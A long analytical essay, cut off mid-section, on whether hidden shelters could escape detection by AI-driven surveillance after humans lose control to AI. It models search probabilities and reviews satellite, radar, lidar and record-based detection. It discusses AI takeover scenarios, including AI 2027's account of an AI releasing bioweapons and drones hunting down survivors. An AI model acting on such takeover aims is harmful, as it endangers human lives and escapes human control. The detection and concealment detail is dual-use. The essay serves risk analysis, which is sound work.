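# Could hidden human shelters escape detection by AI-driven surveillance?

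## Hidden shelters and who would search for them

A refuge, or shelter, is a place stocked and staffed in advance so that a group can outlive a global catastrophe and later help rebuild. Some existing places come close, though nobody planned them as refuges. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) pointed to Switzerland's communal bunkers, which number about 300,000 and have food for four and a half months, and to American nuclear submarines, whose crews of over 100 can stay underwater for more than 90 days.

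Most writing on refuges is about surviving nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. A smaller, less formal discussion concerns whether a refuge could also outlast a loss of control to artificial intelligence, in which AI systems hold power over people and people cannot take it back. This worry is no longer fringe. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Unlike a fallout shelter, a shelter against this danger may have to hide from the threat itself, because the AI systems may be searching for it.

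### Where the idea comes from

The economist Robin Hanson worked out when a refuge would make a difference at all. The answer given by Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, turns on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. Let T be the population beforehand, D the number who die and S the severity of the event, roughly the number it would kill if there were no limit on victims. Hanson proposed

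1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

A small disaster then kills about S people, while the death toll of a huge one approaches the total population, T, without reaching it. When S is nine times T, one person in ten survives. Fitting the curve to the record of war deaths gives a yearly chance of one in 500,000 for an event that leaves fewer than 100 people, and less than one in three million for an event that kills everyone. Refuges matter for events that leave some survivors but too few to recover. Hanson took 100 people living close together as the minimum, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas, and estimated that they could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

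*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Karim Jebari (2015), borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineering to protect against "black swans", disasters that nobody foresees. It proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people in them at all times. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), sets "surface independence" as the gold standard, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Turchin and Green, adds islands to a list of proposed refuges that already included Moon colonies and converted nuclear submarines.

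In this literature, the purpose of secrecy is to hide refuges from other people in trouble. Hanson thought a refuge might have to be secret so that desperate survivors would not loot it, and imagined hidden rooms deep in a mine. Baum and colleagues list secrecy as a desirable quality for much the same reason. Later work on pandemics does not discuss secrecy, which is not needed to keep out a virus. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* looks instead at how whole jurisdictions such as Western Australia kept COVID-19 out.

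Beckstead considered hostile AI but set it aside. In his account, a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then have advantages that help civilisation recover when others could not. He thinks runaway AI fails the second condition, as does alien invasion, because such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". That is nearly his whole argument on the point. It may be right, but it treats finding people and killing them as a single problem, although one can be possible without the other.

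### When the threat can search

The best-known description of such a search is a single sentence in AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI named Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. The few survivors, listed as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines", are then "mopped up" by drones. The passage does not explain how the drones find them.

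*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records in prediction tournaments, and eleven people who were seriously worried about AI. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. One of the sceptics' main reasons was that killing everyone is hard. The worried group knew this argument well and could restate it, but the two sides disagreed about, among other things, whether killing everyone would stay hard for an advanced AI. That disagreement doesn't explain the whole dispute, because the medians were still 1% and 32% for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, an outcome that a few hidden survivors wouldn't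 change.

This argument is less reassuring for shelters because the forecasters rely on people who live scattered in remote places and threaten nobody. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, restates the argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* with an exception. It says an AI might ignore such people "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization", which is the purpose of a refuge. AISafety.info's own reply to the forecasters is that an AI's industry could grow until it covers or scorches the surface, killing people whom nobody was hunting. Concealment would not protect them from that. It matters only if an AI in control would have some reason to search, which is a separate question.

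It is also doubtful that the ending would be so clean. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that air filters, ultraviolet lamps, fast detection of new viruses and AI-assisted defence could make a biological attack fail at least in part. He says this requires that local authorities are not puppets of the leading AI, that it cannot hack their defences all at once, and that people still want to defend themselves. These are conditions for not losing control in the first place, so they do little for a shelter built in case control is lost. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than in the scenario, but still thought the outlook grim. A messier outcome would probably be better for a hidden group, because damaged ground stations and large numbers of other survivors would hinder a search.

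The older theory fits a threat that searches for survivors poorly in two ways. Hanson's curve describes a single blow, where the number of survivors depends on how severe the blow was and how tough or lucky people were. A threat that searches can return repeatedly for the people the first blow missed.

The other trouble is with the design advice, a good part of which now works against the people inside:

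- Keeping a refuge occupied at all times means traffic, and Hanson suggested rotating the occupants.
- Monitoring the outside world, which both Hanson and Baum and colleagues recommend, needs some connection to the surface.
- Waste heat has to go somewhere. Baum and colleagues treat this as a question of comfort and engineering, but it is also a possible giveaway.
- Selling places leaves records. By November 2012 the American firm Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned spaces, according to Beckstead, which makes a long list of people to start from.

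### Signatures and observers

A *signature* is any measurable effect that distinguishes a site from its surroundings, such as heat, disturbed soil, a radio emission, or a purchase record. The *background* is the natural and ordinary human variation from which an observer has to distinguish a signature. A patch of ground that is slightly too warm in January could lie above a shelter or a leaking hot-water pipe. A *false alarm* occurs when a search flags a place that has no shelter, and in a planet-wide search false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. *Cueing* means using one source of information to choose where to point a slower or more expensive sensor next. For example, an odd order for ventilation equipment might lead an analyst to old satellite pictures of the delivery address, and the pictures might justify sending a drone.

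How well a shelter can be hidden depends on who is searching. This section distinguishes three kinds of observer, because claims that are true of one are often false of another.

A **level-one observer** is a present-day state or company that uses AI to analyse the sensor data and records it can access. An example is an intelligence agency that runs image-recognition software on satellite pictures of a rival's mountains. The agency has a limited budget and other priorities, and it usually cannot read the rival's tax records.

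A **level-two observer** is an AI that controls all existing sensors, archives and records but has built nothing new. No such AI exists. The closest description is Agent-5 in the scenario AI 2027. At the end of 2027, it advises most senior American officials and is within months of knowing everything important that happens in their government. Even Agent-5 falls short, since it still can't access China's files. A level-two observer is dangerous to a shelter mostly because of the archives. It can search pictures and invoices from ten years before it took control, when the builders had no idea that anyone would look.

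A **level-three observer** is an AI with its own industry, able to build new sensors and search robots in large numbers. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI reaches this stage by the end of 2028, with a million new robots a month, and insect-sized drones follow a year later. The numbers are guesses, but a year's output at that rate would be enough to put one robot on every 12 square kilometres of the world's land.

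### The reference shelter

"Shelter" can mean a steel box under a lawn or a command post inside a mountain, and their signatures differ enormously, so estimating what a sensor could detect requires a specific case. The reference shelter holds 100 people for five years. The headcount is Hanson's minimum, and the combination is at least within the range advertised by one maker, Radius Engineering, whose shelters, according to Beckstead, were meant for 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years.

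| Quantity | How it follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Volume dug out | 100 people × 100 m³ each | 10,000 m³ |
| Depth of the roof | chosen for the example | 20 m |
| Dry food | 100 people × 0.6 kg a day × 1,826 days | about 110 tonnes |
| Heat, lowest case | 100 people × about 100 W of body heat | 10 kW |
| Heat, highest case | 100 people × 1 kW each | 100 kW |

Each person's hundred cubic metres, about the volume of a small flat, has to cover living space and a share of the stores, machinery and corridors. That is generous by submarine standards. The total would fill a cube with sides of 21.5 metres. If the rock weighs 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the builders must remove about 25,000 tonnes of it, over two hundred times the weight of the food.

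The lower heat figure follows from the food ration. At about 4 kilocalories per gram, 0.6 kg of dry food supplies 2,400 kilocalories a day, or 10 megajoules, and nearly all of that leaves the body as heat. Averaged over a day, this is about 116 watts per person, which for 100 people rounds down to 10 kilowatts. Whatever machinery a shelter uses, it can't produce much less heat than this while the people in it are alive and eating normally.

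The upper figure is less certain. It allows one kilowatt per person, about what a small electric heater uses running continuously, and this has to cover lighting, air, pumps and cooking on top of body heat. Growing food under lamps would push the total well past 100 kilowatts, so the example relies on stored food. A five-year supply of 110 tonnes, packed at around 600 kilograms per cubic metre, would fill about 180 cubic metres, under 2% of the shelter's volume. Baum and colleagues warn that a stockpile could take up much of a refuge's space, which would be a greater concern for stays of several decades.

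### Noticing, recognising and reaching

A search harms the people in a bunker only if an observer notices the site, then recognises it as a shelter, and then either reaches it or, from a distance, destroys it or cuts it off. People who argue over whether a bunker "could be found" often have different steps in mind.

A refuge can be safe because it is hard to reach, hard to recognise or hard to find. Cheyenne Mountain, the American command bunker in Colorado, is on maps and everyone knows what it is, so its safety depends entirely on being hard to reach. Hanson's secret rooms are in a mine, which any satellite will detect from its roads, machinery and warm air. The rooms are safe as long as nobody recognises that part of the mine is something else. A submarine on patrol has enemies who know that it exists and what it is for, and who would have little trouble sinking it if they could find it.

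In the notation of probability,

P(lost) = P(noticed) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(reached, if recognised).

If each of the three factors had a 50% probability, the shelter would be lost one time in eight. People who consider only sensors, the first factor, will tend to overestimate the danger. In the remark about "little trouble destroying any survivors," Beckstead addresses the third factor and assumes the other two. The formula describes a single search, and the shelter's odds are much worse if an observer repeats the search every year for decades.

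The observer levels affect the three factors unevenly. Moving from level one to level two mostly raises the first two, because an AI that can compare every archive will notice more and make fewer mistakes, but it still has only the weapons and vehicles that people had already built. Level three raises all three factors and also gives the observer a way around the second. An observer with drones to spare can send one to check whether a warm patch is a shelter or a leaking pipe, instead of having to work it out from orbit. The effort this takes depends on how many warm patches there are.

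## How a search over a whole planet finds a rare object

A test for shelters can miss a real one or raise a false alarm over empty ground. With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A heat detector set to flag ground at least half a degree warmer than its surroundings will find more shelters than one set to two degrees, but it will also flag more leaking pipes.

*Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) reports a search for vehicles in images from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which works from aircraft or satellites at night and through cloud. The same detector was run at five thresholds. The loosest found every vehicle, and the strictest raised almost no false alarms. A threshold in between found 97% of the vehicles, with 0.15 false alarms per square kilometre. That meant 22 false alarms over a test area of about 144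 square kilometres, few enough for an analyst to check in a morning. At the same rate, a search of all the world's land would raise about 22 million.

*Detecting Human Interventions on the Landscape* (2017) describes a detector of building works that had difficulty finding the smallest sites when its settings were strict enough to limit false alarms.

### Bayes' rule for a rare target

The world's land covers 149 million square kilometres, which divides into about 15 billion one-hectare cells, each 100 metres square. Suppose that 100 of these cells contain a shelter and that software examines a picture of every cell. It flags 90 of the 100 shelters and only one empty cell in a million, which is far better than the radar detector performed. It still flags about 15,000 empty cells, so the chance that a flagged cell contains a shelter is 90 out of 15,090, or about 0.6%.

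Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(shelter | flag) = P(flag | shelter) × P(shelter) / P(flag).

The vertical bar means "given", and P(flag) covers both real finds and false alarms. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. Before the test, the odds that a given cell holds a shelter are 1 to 150 million. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.000001, or 900,000. Although a flag is very strong evidence, shelters are so rare that the odds after it are still only about 1 to 167.

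Similar software can look excellent when its target is common and poor when its target is rare. *Measuring economic activity from space* (2021) describes a search for flying aircraft in satellite images taken around airports, where aircraft are common. Only 410 of the 25,747 detections, or 1.6%, were false. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for just 16 missile sites. Their detector had scored over 99% in validation. It found all 16 sites but also flagged 338 places that had none, so fewer than 5% of its flags were correct.

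At that rate, a search of all the world's land would produce about half a million false alarms, over thirty times the number in the worked example. Detectors are improving. In the same part of China, an older network produced about 2,100 candidates and the newer one about 350, and both are now old technology. But Cannaday and colleagues could train their software on 101 known missile sites elsewhere in China, all with much the same layout, and nobody has a comparable set of pictures of hidden shelters.

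Only about 0.6% of the flagged cells contain a shelter, but that should not reassure anyone inside one very much. The list includes 90 of the 100 shelters and about 15,000 false alarms, and together they cover about 150 square kilometres, a millionth of the world's land. Rarity protects a shelter only from an observer that needs to be fairly sure before acting and can't easily check the flagged cells. An observer willing to bomb 15,000 empty sites could destroy the 90 shelters without knowing which cells they were in.

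### Two tests are better than one, if they are independent

Now suppose the observer runs a heat test on the flagged cells. It also finds nine shelters in ten, and it raises a false alarm on one empty cell in a thousand. The heat test flags only about 15 of the 15,000 empty cells, along with 81 of the shelters, so a cell flagged by both tests has an 84% chance of containing a shelter. Two mediocre tests can therefore be more useful than one good one, although 19 shelters now escape instead of 10. The observer could find 99 of the 100 by accepting a flag from either test, but would then have to run the heat test everywhere and would get 15 million false alarms.

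The calculation assumes that an empty cell that triggers the image test is no more likely than any other empty cell to trigger the heat test. Small mines are a counterexample. A mine leaves piles of spoil (the rock and soil removed by digging), gives off warm air and uses electricity, and its operators buy ventilation fans, so mining alone could trigger tests on several channels. If 1% of the image test's false alarms are places like this, and all of them trigger the heat test, eleven times as many empty cells remain as under the original assumption.

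| Tests passed | Shelters left | Empty cells left | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image test only | 90 | 15,000 | 0.6% |
| Image and heat tests, fully independent | 81 | 15 | 84% |
| Image and heat tests, 1% of false alarms shared | 81 | 165 | 33% |

In practice, false alarms share causes. In the radar experiment, ten of the 22 false alarms came from flaws in the radar system and the way it formed images, and a second picture from the same system could well repeat them. The building-works detector also reacted to demolition, land clearing, changes in farming and some natural processes, and sharper pictures of the same place would still show those changes.

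Cannaday and colleagues measured how much extra clues helped by adding detectors for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and combining the results. False alarms fell from 338 to 39 with no site missed, or to 11 with one site missed. These are reductions of about nine and thirty times, which are useful but far less than a thousand. One likely reason is that all the detectors used the same kind of picture, so a place that resembled a missile site as a whole often resembled one in its parts. Clues of different kinds, such as a heat reading and a purchase record, should share fewer innocent causes.

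Misses can share causes too. A builder who hides a shelter's waste heat has probably hidden the invoices as well, so shelters that escape one test may also escape the next. A careless builder is more likely to be exposed by every test. People can also cause shared errors deliberately by using decoys, since a good decoy triggers several tests at once.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Christopher Scolese runs the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates America's spy satellites. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (2026), he conceded that when AI combines different data, the answers are "not always immediately verifiable" and often rest on measurements that people or nature have obscured.

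### Koopman's formula for a moving searcher

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far to trust a flag, but it leaves out how long the looking takes. The theory for that began in the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted a better way to find enemy submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on the problem, derived a formula for a search along a random path:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

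- P is the chance that the searcher has found the object by time t.
- W is the sweep width, the width of the strip that the searcher effectively covers as it moves.
- v is the searcher's speed.
- t is the time spent searching.
- A is the area to search.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula from three assumptions. The object sits still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area A. The searcher's path is random, and its parts are independent of one another. The sensor always detects the object within half a sweep width (W/2) on either side and never detects it farther out. If a path of length L is divided into n equal pieces, each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so its chance of missing the object is 1 − WL/(nA). The chance that all n pieces miss is (1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows. Since L is speed times time, Koopman's formula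 follows.

The formula works just as well for a sensor that doesn't meet the last assumption. For example, a sensor that detects half the objects in a strip 200 metres wide has a sweep width of 100 metres.

A drone with a sweep width of 100 metres, flying at 20 metres per second, sweeps 7.2 square kilometres an hour. If the search area is 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon, the drone needs about 58 days to sweep an area equal to the whole. Wvt/A is then 1, and the chance of success is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, rather than 100%, because a random path crosses some ground several times and misses other parts. Reaching 95% takes about 174 days. A hundred drones reach 63% in about 14 hours and 95% in under two days.

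Flying in parallel sweeps works better than searching at random, but how much better depends on the sensor. After the same 58 days of flying, parallel sweeps would find the object 100% of the time with a perfect sensor and 79% of the time under the Coast Guard's traditional model of a human lookout. With a weak sensor that detects only a quarter of the objects in a much wider strip, they would find it 68% of the time, barely more often than a random search, so careful flying helps little when the object's signature is faint.

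By this formula, a level-three observer with a million drones like this one, a month's output of robots in AI 2027, could sweep an area equal to all the world's land in about 21 hours if the drones never had to land. But this assumes a sweep width of 100 metres, which depends on what the sensor can physically detect. For an ordinary camera above the reference shelter with its entrance covered, the width could be close to zero, and if it is zero, adding drones doesn't help. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) includes a proof that under the best search plan the chance of finding a stationary object approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, but this doesn't help a searcher whose sensor can't detect the object at all.

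### How cueing shrinks the search

The cheapest way to speed up a search is usually to reduce the search area, A. If a delivery record shows that the shelter is within a given 100 square kilometres, one drone has a 63% chance of finding it in 14 hours, the same chance a hundred drones would have without the record.

The cue also makes each flag more likely to be a real find. One shelter in 100 square kilometres is one in 10,000 cells, compared with one in 150 million over the whole planet. With the same software and images, the chance that a flag is real rises from 0.6% to about 99%.

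Search-and-rescue teams already work this way. The Coast Guard tells coordinators to investigate vigorously from the first alert, because clues about where the survivors are can save a lot of flying. It compares this to oil prospecting, where companies study the geology first, then set off small explosions to map the rock, and only then pay for drilling.

Software can automate this sequence. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes a system that first looks for candidate regions in coarse images, with pixels 10 metres across. It then examines those regions more closely and drops any that show no sign of site preparation or active building. In the missile-site search, an earlier version of the method cut the search area from 90,000 square kilometres to about 135. Reviewing the candidates took about 42 minutes, 81 times faster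 than a traditional search by eye, and the search found two newer sites.

A weakness of cueing is that later steps can't recover what an earlier step discarded. GeoWATCH discards any candidate region smaller than 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football pitch, so a smaller dig would never reach the closer examination. Leads can also be wrong. If the delivery record has only a 50% chance of pointing to the right area, the drone's 63% chance of detection falls to about 32%. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* shows that, when several leads conflict, making a search plan from each lead's map and combining the plans can work better than merging the leads into one map of likely places.

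### What AI makes cheaper

For decades, hidden sites had some protection because nobody had time to look at all the satellite images. Robert Cardillo, a former director of America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such images, described that period to Federal News Network: "either a human exploited it, or it didn't get exploited". "Exploited" here means examined. In a 2017 NGA speech, *Small Satellites Big Data*, he estimated that examining the next 20 years of images by hand would take eight million analysts. Federal News Network gives six million, so the figure is best read as meaning that the task would be impossible by hand.

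The US Air Force had a similar problem with drone video. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Lance Menthe and colleagues at the research organisation RAND counted 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock drone patrol. New wide-area cameras were about to multiply the amount of video, and at the same staffing rate the service would have needed up to 117,000 analysts by 2015, a third of its active-duty force. RAND called this a "scare number" and described ways to reduce it. The Air Force's intelligence chief still took the problem seriously, putting the need at over 100,000 analysts and the existing force at roughly 6,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR*.

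Software has removed much of this bottleneck. In *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), one graphics card searched 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours and found 3,200 gas wells. At that speed, a hundred cards could search one set of pictures of all the world's land in about a day. Finding smaller objects takes sharper pictures and more time. A search for aircraft over Crimea, which is much smaller than Pennsylvania, took 12 hours.

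The agencies now work at this scale. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then the NGA's director, said the agency stores more than 290 petabytes of data and uses AI to sift "millions" of detections a day. He also said that a team of 20 using its Maven software had matched a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. That comparison is about choosing targets quickly, which is easier than finding a place nobody knows about. Markham (2026) made a more modest claim to Congress in *National Security Space Programs*, that automated tools do about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work.

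Joining records is also getting easier. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems that the American military used to analyse data. Once images, signals and documents are in one place, software can compare them and rank the candidates, as cueing requires. But in July 2026 the NGA was still looking for commercial AI to detect changes across the whole world, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026). These limits apply to a level-one observer, while a level-two observer could use far more of the world's computers to analyse the same archives.

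Better analysis can't recover a signal the sensor never recorded or bring a satellite back overhead sooner. One commercial fleet can photograph a chosen place up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, according to *Smartflow* (2025), which leaves gaps during the day and no coverage at night. Markham told a conference in May 2026 that some people believe the agency already knows everything all the time, and said, "I wish that were true" (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Gaps between pictures help hide brief events, such as a delivery or an open hatch, but they give a finished shelter little protection because it will still be there on the next pass.

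Someone or something also has to check the candidates. The Coast Guard notes that rescuers often have to inspect each detected object by eye before they know what it is. If 100 teams each visited one flagged cell a day, they would need 150 days to check the 15,000 in the worked example. Checking the half a million false alarms implied by the missile-site search would take them almost 14 years. A state can't send such teams into a rival's mountains. A level-three observer's drones could replace the teams, but they would still need a sensor that works on a sealed shelter.

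## Overhead imagery and the marks of digging

No satellite can photograph a sealed chamber 20 metres underground, but digging one takes months of heavy work on the surface and leaves marks, some of which last for decades. A search from above is mostly a search for these marks, and it can succeed long after the work has stopped if earlier images were kept.

### The marks in the order they appear

Digging at a remote site usually starts with cutting a new track, several metres wide, because trucks and drilling machines need firm ground. The track is narrower than the pixels in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are 10 metres across. It still changes the colour of every pixel it crosses, and software can detect a long chain of slightly changed pixels more easily than a single one.

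Next the builders clear ground for parking, fuel, cabins and stores, and then bring in machinery. Bare soil contrasts strongly with forest or pasture, but much less with desert or a ploughed field. A 10-metre excavator spans about 33 pixels in the sharpest commercial images, at 30 centimetres per pixel, and about three pixels in the coarser images that cover much of the planet every day. Three pixels are too few to identify a machine, but enough to show that something large has moved since the previous day.

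Tunnelling produces spoil, which is the hardest mark to avoid because the size of the shelter determines its volume. A working shelter also needs portals (tunnel mouths) and air vents, though these are much smaller than the spoil piles. A round vent one metre across covers about nine 30-centimetre pixels, too few to distinguish it from a well cover or a boulder.

Finally, in a wet climate, plants can cover the bare soil again within a few seasons, though the new growth is all the same age and often of different species from the plants around it. In a desert, wheel tracks can stay visible for decades. Most of these marks are around the entrance, the road and the spoil. The ground directly above the people may look entirely normal, because grass roots are far too short to be affected by a roof 20 metres down.

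### Where 25,000 tonnes of rock goes

The reference shelter needs a hole of 10,000 cubic metres. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. If it swells by half, a common allowance for blasted rock, the builders have to dispose of 15,000 cubic metres. That would fill 1,500 trucks carrying 10 cubic metres each, or about 17 tonnes per load. Over a working year of 250 days, this means six loads a day, or twelve truck journeys counting return trips.

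Spread one metre deep, the spoil would cover 1.5 hectares, about two football pitches. Piled in a cone with sides at 37 degrees, about as steep as loose rock will hold, it would be 53 metres across and 20 metres high. The cone would cover only about 2,200 square metres. GeoWATCH discards regions smaller than 7,200 square metres, so a system like it might discard the cone unless the region also included the cleared ground around it. But a cone that tall would cast a long shadow and stand out on any map of ground heights. Trucking the rock away would remove the heap, but would take twelve journeys a day, which an observer could notice.

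Digging out 10,000 cubic metres for a reference shelter would be conspicuous on a remote hillside but not in a growing city, where an underground car park with a hundred spaces needs a hole of roughly that size. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports that India's housing ministry cited estimates of 150 to 500 million tonnes of construction and demolition waste a year. The difference between those estimates equals the spoil from 14,000 reference shelters.

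### Cameras

The table gives typical figures for the main overhead sensors in late 2026.

| Method | Detail | How often | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, broad coverage | 3–4 m pixels | about daily | cloud, night, ground under trees |
| Optical, sharpest commercial | 30 cm pixels | up to 15 times a day at chosen places | the same, and places nobody has ordered |
| SAR, free (Sentinel-1) | about 5 × 20 m | every 6–12 days | small objects, ground under dense leaves |
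| SAR, sharpest commercial | about 25 cm | daily or better at chosen places | slopes facing away, places nobody has ordered |
| Radar interferometry | movements of millimetres to centimetres | every 6–12 days | ground with changing plants, snow or ploughing |
| Multispectral (Sentinel-2) | 10–60 m pixels, 13 colour bands | about every 5 days | cloud, spoil under fresh soil |
| Hyperspectral | 30 m pixels, over 200 colour bands | at chosen places, days to weeks apart | cloud, small marks |
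| Airborne lidar | several measurements per square metre | once, or years apart | anywhere no aircraft has surveyed |

No satellite company offers both the sharpest pictures and daily coverage of the planet. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (2026) compares two American firms. Planet has about 200 satellites, which together photograph much of the Earth every day. Vantor has ten, which can resolve an object the size of a cutting board but have to be pointed at places a customer has chosen. Getting sharp pictures of an unknown site therefore depends on other information first indicating where to look.

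Igor Morić of Princeton University calculated that all commercial imaging satellites combined could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American. At level one, nobody can use them that way because they belong to competing companies with their own customers. A level-two observer could use the whole fleet from the start. Clouds would still block some images, but a dig that lasts a year would almost certainly have clear days.

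### Radar and sinking ground

Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and record the echoes. An antenna small enough to launch would give a blurred picture by itself, so synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path to get the sharpness of a much longer antenna. Rubble appears bright because it scatters the pulse in all directions, some of it back to the satellite, while a smooth road reflects the pulse away and appears dark.

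Each echo also has a phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. Untouched gravel gives almost the same pattern of phases on every pass. If a truck drives over it, the stones shift by a few centimetres and the pattern changes, even though the ground looks the same in a photograph. Rain, wind-blown plants and farm work also change the pattern, so this test works best in dry, bare places, where wheel tracks also last longest.

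Interferometry uses the phase to measure how far the ground has moved. If the surface sinks by a distance d along the line to the satellite, the pulse travels 2d farther there and back, and the phase changes by

Δφ = 4πd/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. Sentinel-1 has a wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres, so one full cycle of phase corresponds to 2.8 centimetres of movement.

The ground above a new tunnel settles slightly into the hole. In soft ground, engineers often expect the surface to lose a volume equal to about 1% of what they dig out. For the reference shelter, that loss is 100 cubic metres. Spread over a bowl 60 metres wide, it lowers the surface by an average of roughly 3.5 centimetres, which is more than a full cycle and fairly easy to detect on bare ground. In strong rock, the loss might be a tenth as large or less. A drop of 3.5 millimetres is an eighth of a cycle, and changes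 in soil moisture or in the air between the satellite and the ground can easily produce the same signal, though averaging many passes helps. Under forest or crops, even the larger drop could be missed.

The ground sinks mostly during the dig and soon afterward, so an observer that starts searching ten years later would need radar data from that time.

### Soil and plants

Healthy leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, which people can't see. Analysts combine the two in a vegetation index:

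NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

A leafy patch that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.82, while bare soil that reflects 25% and 20% has an NDVI of 0.11. Clearing a hectare of pasture makes the index drop sharply within days, and analysts can estimate when the clearing happened from the index's slow recovery over the following years. Harvests, fires and droughts cause similar drops, although a harvest usually recurs every year and follows the edges of a field.

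Multispectral satellites measure about a dozen bands of colour, which is enough for this index. Hyperspectral satellites, such as Germany's EnMAP and Italy's PRISMA, measure more than 200 narrow bands and can distinguish some minerals. Clays, for example, absorb light at a wavelength near 2.2 micrometres. Rock from 20 metres down is less weathered than the surface, so fresh spoil may have a different spectrum from the surrounding ground. EnMAP and PRISMA have pixels 30 metres across, so the one-metre layer would fill about 17 pixels and the cone only two or three. They also detect light reflected from only a very thin surface layer, so the mineral signal disappears once soil and plants cover the rock.

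### Lidar and the Maya site

Trees hide the ground from cameras and most radar. Lidar partly overcomes this by firing laser pulses from an aircraft and timing the reflections. Most pulses hit leaves, but some pass through gaps in the canopy and reach the soil. Software then removes the reflections from the leaves and maps the bare ground.

*My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours* describes how Miotti asked AI agents in October 2026 to look for ruins in public NASA lidar of Mexico. The agents turned about 1,200 square kilometres of survey strips into images. Then 48 of them searched the images overnight for pyramids, platforms and plazas, rejecting natural hills, sinkholes and roads. They worked from a written guide to what to look for, without a specially trained detector.

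The agents flagged many sites and then searched the literature and archives for each. One hilltop, with a levelled plaza and an oval pyramid 8 to 12 metres tall under 10 to 17 metres of forest, seemed to be unrecorded. Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History replied that it had no registered site there. The story spread as a discovery until archaeologists pointed out that a 2025 paper had already mapped the site, and Miotti corrected the account on 11 November. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the archaeologist Sarah Parcak as saying that a site's absence from the government's database "doesn't mean it is unknown/unmapped".

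The correction offers little reassurance to anyone worried about being found, because it means that specialists had independently identified the same ruin. That is better evidence that the agents' detection was sound than an unconfirmed discovery would have been. The agents made their mistake when searching for earlier papers. Some details still needed a check on the ground. Miotti suggested that a flat-bottomed hollow might be an ancient reservoir, but added, "Or it's just a hole", and the account describes no visit to check.

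Searching all the world's land this way would take about 124,000 times as much work, or one night for six million agents and four months for 48,000. A powerful observer could probably afford the computing, but lidar data for all that land does not exist. Miotti first wanted to search Peru but gave up because public coverage there was poor and commissioning a survey would have required permits and money. A level-three observer could fly the missing surveys itself.

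It is also hard to date earthworks from a single lidar survey, which records only the shape of the ground on the day of the flight. A levelled terrace could be ten years old or a thousand. Two surveys are much more useful, because subtracting one from the other shows where the ground has risen or dropped. A metre of new spoil over 1.5 hectares would be obvious. The NASA data over the Maya hilltop dates from 2013, so it can't show anything dug there later.

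Even a clear detection can be hard to follow up on foot. After another airborne survey found a 37-acre Maya settlement on the Yucatán peninsula, the team had to cut a three-mile path with machetes to reach it (Semafor, *Ancient Mayan city discovered in Mexican jungle*, 2026).

### How software finds a change

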